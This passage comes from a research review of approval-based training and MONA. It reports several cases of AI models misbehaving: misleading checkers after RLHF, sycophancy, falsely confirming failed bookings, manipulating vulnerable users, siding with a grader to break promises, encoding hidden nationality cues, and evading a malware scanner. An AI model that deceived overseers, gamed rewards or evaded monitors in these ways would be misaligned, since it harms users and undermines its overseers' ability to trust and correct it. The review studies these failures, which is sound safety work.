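where K is the KL divergence the designer allows. Since log 1,000,000 is twice log 1,000, a thousand times as much data raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The formula also suggests letting K grow in line with log M. A smaller K leaves possible gains unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

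The upper limit comes from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. An agent can't reliably do better than the best answer in its data, and the expected maximum of N such draws grows only as √log N. Noise in the comparisons doesn't change this rate. In the proof, each answer's score is the fraction of its comparisons it won, so most of the noise averages out before the agent picks the highest-scoring answer.

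To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With accurate labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain as M changed. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data before the pattern becomes clear.

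These results are encouraging about noise but provide little evidence about bias. The label errors were random and were most common when two answers were nearly equal in quality. Real people may also make the same mistake repeatedly, and the reward model would learn that mistake more accurately if it were trained on more of their comparisons.

Combining several reward models has a similar limitation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a larger reward model isn't always feasible. An alternative is to train several and combine their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious combinations have substantially reduced over-optimisation in experiments, particularly with noisy labels. Suppose three models score one way of deleting the files 10, 4 and 2, and score ARCHIVE 5.5, 5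 and 4.5. The lowest scores are 2 and 4.5, so ARCHIVE wins. But if all three learned from an overseer who believes the glowing report, they might score that report 7.2, 7 and 6.8, and its lowest score would still beat ARCHIVE's 4.5.

### Do errors make the agent dull or dangerous?

In his 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that approval-based agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but he won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice the poor work and could correct it. Christiano contrasts this with an agent with slightly wrong goals, which would have a reason to hide the problem from its user.

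A related argument is that an approval-based agent chooses each action by predicting how the overseer would rate it, and nothing selects its behaviour for a high long-run score. To work against the overseer, it would need many actions that fit together into a plan, and random errors in the predictions are unlikely to produce such a plan.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. When Heath trained an agent on a learned stand-in for approval, it usually failed at the task but never hacked the reward. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of a score in the loan task, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention it openly. They think this was because the model already tended not to, so training had little such behaviour to reinforce.

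Suppose no rating is wrong by more than e. The chosen action's true value is then at most 2e below the best action's, because the chosen action can be overrated by at most e and the best one underrated by at most e. This bound holds however many actions the agent considers.

But this guarantee requires the limit to hold for every action the agent might find. A learned model of approval is likely to be most accurate on actions similar to those in its training data. An agent that searches millions of possibilities can find actions very different from those, and it will favour whatever the model overrates most. In the disk example, the glowing report is overrated by 6 points, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 12, which is more than the range of true values.

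Kwa and colleagues tried this kind of search on one of their reward models, using an algorithm that repeatedly changes a text to raise its score. The best text it found scored about 1.9 points above a chatbot's average answer, although the chatbot was about as likely to write it as a random string. The search had therefore found a serious mistake in the reward model, but the extra score was small. An ordinary search among the chatbot's own answers would have raised the score far more for the same KL divergence. Better search methods might find larger errors.

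Such errors can make the agent ineffective or harmful, depending on their cause. If they are unrelated to quality, the agent wastes its effort on them. Even in the case Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, the agent ends up about as useful as it was before training. Optimisation does more damage when the features that raise the rating also make the action worse. In the example with three answers, picking the highest-rated of 100 reduced the average quality from 0.74 to 0.47.

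Christiano's argument is therefore convincing for random errors and for agents that consider only a few ordinary actions, but much weaker for an agent that searches hard for actions that score highly under a learned model. He claims that Hugh would soon notice a mistake, except when Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal it. The glowing report shows that an overseer can also approve of concealment without meaning to. The overseer rates the report highly because it hides the poor work, so the high rating gives them no reason to look for a problem.

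One safeguard in Christiano's essay is for Hugh to sometimes require Arthur to consult him when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows. In the disk example, the overseer would have to rate ASK above 7 for it to be chosen over the glowing report, without knowing that the report was misleading.

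## Do models trained on approval learn to win it by misleading people?

The overseer in the disk example gives the glowing report a 7 because the agent wrote it to be believed. Such an error is worse than noise, which averages out, because wording that reliably adds 6 points becomes more common with each round of training. This can happen without the agent planning any deception, because even short-horizon training will reinforce a phrase the agent happens to use if it slightly raises the average rating.

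Adding raters brings the majority verdict closer to what the typical rater thinks, so it doesn't protect against an agent that can fool the typical rater. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of believing a false report, a majority of five raters will believe it 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. But if each rater's chance is 60%, those figures rise to 68% for five raters and about 98% for 101.

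Some studies of language models show only that people rate misleading or flattering answers highly, so the ratings can be exploited. Others show that a model became more misleading after training on such ratings. Very few test whether a model pursues approval itself, in which case it would behave differently if it came to believe that its grader liked something else.

### Sycophancy and human preferences

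Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

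To test whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these labels and was right on 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

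Training can magnify an effect of that size. Suppose people prefer the flattering version of an answer 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score difference of ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. If developers maximise the score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the best policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

e^(0.24/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds rise about elevenfold, so flattering answers would go from 20% to about 74% of the total. This assumes that the two versions are equally good in every other way and that training reaches the best policy.

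In practice, the effects on sycophancy were mixed. Two kinds fell when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

The researchers also tested whether people could resist a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote one reply that corrected a user who held it and explained why, and another that agreed convincingly. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers weren't the ones being corrected, so wounded pride can't explain their errors. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model preferred the false reply 45% of the time.

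Sharma and colleagues therefore show clearly that the ratings are exploitable, but give only weak evidence that models learned sycophancy from them. Later work makes the link look weaker still. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user:

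| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People only slightly preferred responses that agreed with the user, and often the agreement was warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such data could still teach a model a general habit of agreeing.

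Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three families of small open models, using the copies that developers had released after each training stage. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before preference training. After this fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

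This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause most sycophancy, at least in models of this size. Human approval may still contribute, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, and Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence. They also found that in all three families, the answers people or AI judges preferred activated the model's internal representation of sycophancy more than the rejected answers did.

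### Wrong answers that look right

A sycophantic chatbot may have been sycophantic before anyone rated its answers, so a better test compares the same model before and after training on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison on two tasks. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

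The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated human checkers, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

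The researchers then hired 35 people to check answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check programs, with ten minutes per program. The checkers didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
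|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. In the first row, if five checkers had each accepted wrong answers independently at these rates, a majority vote would have cut the false positive rate from 41% to 33% before training but raised it from 65% to 77% after training.

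The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests the checkers wrote. The checkers worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward answers only for how plausible the argument sounded, not for being right. The model in training was given so little of each story that in about 86% to 88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer, which left it almost nothing to learn except how to persuade. In the programming task,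 the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment exaggerates how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Wen told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either.

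The two results are reasonably consistent. The original experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade when its rater can't check its work, and that real people then believe its mistakes. The rerun suggests that a model will learn to be right instead if it can find the answer and the rater can recognise it. Approval training is therefore most likely to teach persuasion on tasks that are too hard for the rater, the model or both.

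### Would an assistant or a critic help the rater?

Wen and colleagues suggest giving raters AI help, such as a model that writes tests, criticises the answer or argues against it in a debate. The rerun supports the general idea, because bluffing lost most of its advantage when the rater was better informed. But that rater was a reward model rather than a person, and the help it got was the missing story rather than an AI assistant. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tested AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors.

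In the programming study, checkers could run the code and write their own tests, yet false positives rose by 18 points. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so being able to run simple tests gave the checkers little protection. The same could happen with an AI critic, because if the critic's verdict affects the reward, training will favour errors that the critic misses.

An assistant may also learn its rater's bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Instructions can also reduce the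 bias. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, their reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers than it did without the request.

### Singling out the users who can be misled

Chatbot companies can also collect ratings from their users, who may be easier to please than paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on such ratings, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a safety-tuned chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more answers like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

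Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because it could tell the two groups apart, the ratings from the 2% were enough to shape how it treated them. If it had been forced to treat all users alike, the ratings from the other 98% would have trained away this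 behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the chatbot's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a harmful model looked safer. They also used a second language model as a critic to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to catch. This is direct evidence that a critic can push a model towards subtler manipulation.

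Ordinary sycophancy tests often missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

This study goes further than Sharma and colleagues' because the model was almost entirely well behaved at first and learned to manipulate users from their ratings. But the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how many real people would reward it. It also doesn't settle whether the chatbot was pursuing approval. When the researchers had it write private reasoning, it sometimes planned to manipulate the user, but it nearly always justified this as for the user's own good. Since written reasoning can be misleading, Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

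### The GPT-4o update

A similar but milder case occurred in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

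The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

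OpenAI's checks before the release also relied on approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. An error that affects both the training signal and the release test is hard to catch, since the model that has exploited it most will also do best on the test.

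The episode is the best evidence that a commercial model learned sycophancy from real people's approval. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. It published no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

One response would be to keep users' approval out of training. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to manipulate individually because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. The preference data offer some support. In Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own questions, users who made a false claim about a moral or personal matter preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, where paid workers played the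 part of users. In Community Alignment, whose paid raters came from five countries, it was −2.3 points, meaning that raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the raters' role may not explain all of the variation.

Separation wouldn't remove the problem. Over all types of claim, hh-rlhf showed a slightly larger preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena did. Developers would also lose useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. As a compromise, developers could use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations that experts should examine, without rewarding the model for avoiding those ratings. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let expert concerns block a launch even when users liked the model, but it didn't promise to stop training on user feedback.

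### How much do people like flattery?

Recent experiments suggest that people like some agreement but dislike obvious flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict. Yet people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

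In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

Other results suggest a limit to how much approval sycophancy can win. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings improved as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, but fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary AI with an "objective" one and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary AI had the highest average satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective one) and the highest trust.

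Training on ratings like these would probably favour as much agreement as users enjoy without noticing anything wrong, rather than gushing, which developers could spot more easily. None of these four studies trained a model on the ratings, so they show that approval can be exploited but not what a model would learn from it.

Asking people for their reasons might make the ratings more informative. In the experiment with three AIs, people who chose the sycophantic one were especially likely to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer could count votes for usefulness and ignore votes for feeling understood. If people had to give reasons before rating, some might also notice that they were about to reward flattery.

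But the quality of a rater's reasons depends on how well the rater understands the answer. One of Wen and colleagues' checkers accepted a wrong answer and explained that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct", when the model had invented the statistics. Giving reasons could therefore help raters resist flattery that they can recognise on reflection, but not falsehoods they can't detect. None of these experiments tested whether giving reasons first changes the ratings.

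### Measured sycophancy in recent models

Models are still sycophantic, but how much depends heavily on the test. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 26 March 2026, so the figure doesn't cover models released since then.

A single overall score would hide large differences between tests. The final version of Tülu 3, one of the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested, scored 46% on a test of giving up correct answers under pressure, 74% on a test of flattering advice, and 94% on a test of agreeing with users' opinions, where 50% would be neutral.

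Information about the user makes the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Many assistants now remember their users, so they have the kind of cues that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to pick its targets.

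### Does the model pursue approval itself?

A model might flatter people because flattery earned high ratings, without representing the rater at all. Or it might infer what its grader wants and aim for that. These two kinds of model can behave identically until the grader's wishes change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

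They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer wants the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If D is the developer, G the grader and f the behaviour, the measure is

R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f),

where R is how often the model does f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. (For most results, the researchers used log-odds instead of plain rates.) Changing only the beliefs about the grader wouldn't work, because a helpful model might assume that its users want the same thing.

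The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified that party in most cases, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

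| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On neutral questions of coding style, later copies also sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later copies hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

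Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that a model pursues approval as such, but it doesn't show why. A model might treat approval as a goal in itself or as a way to get something else, such as avoiding further changes to its behaviour, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents may have had other effects on the models, although the checks on models with known aims make this less worrying.

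The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, not a person. Højmark and colleagues also count reward models as graders, and they cite work by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which models learned that reward models prefer certain behaviour and then adopted it. Training on human ratings could plausibly have the same effect, but the o3 results don't test this. A direct test would use documents about what human raters reward, and compare copies of a model from before and after RLHF.

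The result also affects what better raters can achieve. If a model has only learned habits that earn approval, correcting the ratings should gradually replace the bad habits with good ones. A model that aims at the grader's approval would also respond to better ratings, perhaps faster, but its good behaviour would depend on believing someone was checking. The late copy of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under those conditions would have made it look trustworthy.

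## How far should approval depend on results, and what does caution cost?

Persuasive wording works best on an overseer who rates an action before seeing what it achieved. In the disk example, the user probably wouldn't give the glowing report a 7 after finding the disk still full. But MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking only if the overseer doesn't wait for the results. Such an overseer will also reject some good plans whose merits are hard to foresee.

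The restrictiveness of a training signal is the number of useful actions it leaves unrewarded or penalised. Approval is restrictive because, as Christiano observed, an approval-based agent can't do better than the lesser of its own ability and the overseer's. Suppose an agent can find 100 useful actions and the overseer sees the point of 60. Training leaves the other 40 unrewarded. If a stronger agent finds 200 and the same overseer sees the point of 80, the number left out rises to 120. (An impact penalty can also make a signal restrictive, by lowering the scores of useful actions that change a lot.)

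### Move 37

The standard example of a good action that approval would have ruled out is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, says the program's 37th move in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have chosen it.

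Farquhar and colleagues write that top players first thought Move 37 was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Training an agent on those players' approval would have given it little incentive to learn the move. AlphaGo could learn it safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward is less exact, a strategy that nobody understands may score highly because it is good, or because the reward is wrong in situations nobody has seen before. A restrictive approval signal excludes both kinds of strategy.

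Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to see some of the point. Filan suspects that a strong amateur would have rated the move poorly, while a top professional might have rated it well. He thinks some of AI's opening moves are better examples, because people saw why they worked only after following the game about ten moves further. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and it helped him win, so a move can evidently be very rare in human play and still make sense to a human.

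People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Lindner told Filan that he regularly reads research proposals and thinks someone should definitely do them, though he would never have come up with them. An approval-based agent is therefore limited by the overseer's ability to judge actions, which may be well above their ability to think of them. Filan proposed measuring the difference by training a Go program on the judgement of a much weaker one, about as good as a strong amateur, and seeing how far it could surpass the weaker program. Lindner expected the trained program might become significantly superhuman with a good enough approval signal, but would still miss some exceptional moves.

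### Six ways to construct approval

How restrictive approval is depends on how the overseer arrives at it. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. **The overseer imagines finishing the task.** They predict how they would carry on after the agent's action, and approve if it would help them. This shuts out any plan they couldn't complete themselves. The agent can still gain by making a single action look more helpful than it is.
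2. **The overseer judges the action's value to the agent.** They assume the agent will carry on, without seeing what it does, and approve if they can see why the action is useful. This allows plans that the overseer can follow but couldn't carry out. It shuts out plans they can't follow, and it still rewards an action that merely looks useful.
3. **A stronger predictor judges the action.** The overseer might hire a research team or open a prediction market. The agent can now learn any plan that the predictor understands. But the predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack, and the overseer will then approve of the hack's first step.
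4. **The overseer finishes the task in a simulation.** Approval depends on the score they reach, which shuts out plans that need the agent's own skill later on. It also shuts out hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. The agent can still gain by nudging them into completing a hack without realising it.
5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulation.** This rewards whatever works in the simulation, including hacks. It shuts out only strategies, good or bad, that rely on features of the real world that the simulation lacks.
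6. **The agent finishes the task in reality.** The overseer waits for the final reward and credits each action with what followed. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it lets multi-step hacks back in.

An invented version of the disk example shows how the methods differ. The user judges success by a monitor that displays free space, and the agent chooses among four two-step plans. ARCHIVE is a plan the user could carry out. COMPRESS ends with a program whose purpose the user understands but that the user couldn't write. RESHUFFLE first moves files around in a way that makes no sense to the user, which lets the agent free a lot of space in the second step. REDIRECT points the monitor at an empty disk, then reads the result. The table shows whether each method rewards the first step of each plan.

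| Source of approval | ARCHIVE | COMPRESS | RESHUFFLE | REDIRECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer imagines finishing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overseer judges value to the agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger predictor | Yes | Yes | If the predictor understands it | If the predictor foresees only the reading |
| Overseer finishes in simulation | Yes | No | No | If the overseer trusts the monitor |
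| Agent finishes in simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the simulation includes the monitor |
| Agent finishes in reality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving up safety doesn't always give the agent more freedom. In this example, having the overseer finish in a simulation rewards fewer good plans than having them judge the action's value, and it can also reward REDIRECT. Its advantage is that the overseer can try things out instead of predicting them.

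Farquhar and colleagues expect that asking the overseer to judge the action's value to the agent will often be the right choice, and they used this method in their main language-model experiments. They are less consistent about prediction markets. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post introducing MONA lists them among the acceptable sources of approval. The MONA paper also allows them, but warns that traders in the loan task might notice a hidden clue to the applicant's nationality and predict a high score without mentioning the clue.

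### How roll-outs brought hacking back

The loan task, in which the agent summarises applications without mentioning nationality, also tested approval based on simulated results. In the researchers' artificial data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality did so every time.

In this version, a frozen model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Playing out the rest of a task like this is called a roll-out. Training still counted only the current step, and the agent could not cooperate with its later self because another model made the decision.

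Reward hacking soon returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had done something similar. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as showing "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income".

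The roll-out had created a new route from the agent's action to its approval:

summary → frozen model's decision → score → approval

Freezing the second model stops it from learning a private code with the agent, but it can still respond to ordinary cues such as tone. To separate these two effects, Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the summaries written by the agent from ordinary training. Early on, the frozen model used them almost as well as the agent did. Later the agent did much better, which suggests that it had learned to write clues that it was especially good at reading.

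The trick worked only because the score rewarded decisions based on nationality. If the score had measured fair lending accurately, the same roll-outs would have discouraged biased summaries. Basing approval on results is therefore dangerous when the measure of those results is wrong or the agent can interfere with it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about how well MONA can perform. Let V(s) be the total reward that some policy π would collect on average from state s onwards. Both theorems set the approval for an action to the expected value of V in the next state, s′. The MONA agent then picks the action a that maximises

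rᴵ(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

which is the reward for this step plus what π would collect if it took over afterwards.

The first theorem covers ideal approval, where π is the best possible policy. The agent then chooses the best first action in every state, so its policy is also optimal. A short training horizon therefore doesn't have to limit performance. But the theorem assumes that the overseer knows how much reward the best possible policy would earn from every state, and an overseer with that knowledge would have little need for the agent's judgement.

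"Optimal" here also means optimal for the reward as written. In Camera Dropbox, the MONA agent would have learned to block the camera if approval had been based on the best policy for the written reward instead of on the intended behaviour. Filan made the same point to Lindner, saying that MONA is just ordinary reinforcement learning if approval equals an action's true long-run value under the written reward.

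The second theorem allows π to be any expert, even an imperfect one. It guarantees that, from every state, the MONA agent collects at least as much reward on average as the expert. The proof uses the standard policy improvement theorem. The agent could always copy the expert's next action, so it chooses a different action only if that action is at least as good when the expert takes over afterwards. The same is true at every later step.

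Suppose an expert Go player would win 60% of the time from some position against a certain opponent. An unusual move would raise this to 65% if the expert then took over. Another move would win 80% of the time if a much stronger player took over, but only 50% if the expert did. The agent plays the unusual move and wins at least 65% of the time, because it can also improve on the expert's later moves. But it has no reason to play the move that could have won 80% of the time.

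Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement. In principle, the overseer could then base approval on the improved agent and train again. Repeating this is a standard algorithm called policy iteration, which eventually finds the best policy for the written reward if the problem is small enough. Each round makes approval less restrictive, but if the best policy for that reward is a hack, the agent will eventually learn it.

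The second theorem assumes that training finds the best action in every state, and that the overseer knows exactly how well the expert would do from each one. As with ratings, errors of up to e can reduce the reward by up to 2e per choice, or 2eT over T choices. In a 50-step task, errors of 0.01 could reduce it by 50 × 0.02 = 1 in the worst case, which is the entire reward for delivering a box in Camera Dropbox.

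### The cost of caution in practice

A MONA agent will usually collect less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Whether it is less useful depends on how much of the ordinary agent's reward comes from hacking, as it did in the test-writing experiment. Collecting approval also costs money. Lindner said training on one step at a time might save some computing, but probably not enough to cover the cost of the approval.

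In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers against using MONA on the systems of the time, and suggested better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Their example is an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner might catch the malicious code, but ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer saw a benefit in it.

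Perfect approval isn't available outside toy problems, so a practical version would need a learned overseer. Heath built one for Camera Dropbox in March 2026, using two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second.

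| | Perfect approval | Best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The two 0% hacking rates mean different things. With perfect approval, the agent did the task honestly. With the learned overseer, it did neither the task nor the hack about 88% of the time. Its average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 it would have received for wandering for all 50 steps. The hack takes more steps than the task, and an agent that had learned nothing would also hack close to 0% of the time.

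Heath makes this point himself, and says longer training might lead to either good performance or renewed hacking. Most of his settings also had only one training run, so luck may have affected the results. A useful comparison would be an agent given ordinary rewards for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the lack of hacking under the learned overseer would be only weak evidence for MONA.

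One of the classifiers was also trained to recognise the hack from labelled examples, so the score penalised hacking directly. A real overseer might lack such examples, and MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody knows what the hack looks like. A stronger test would train the learned overseer only on intended behaviour and then check whether a fully trained agent found the hack.

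A learned overseer can also become less accurate as the agent changes. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts how users will respond to an answer and uses the predictions to improve a chatbot. The predictions were about 75% accurate on recorded conversations. The paper warns that this may not be enough to improve new answers safely, because accuracy may change when answers differ from the recorded ones. It recommends a final test with people.

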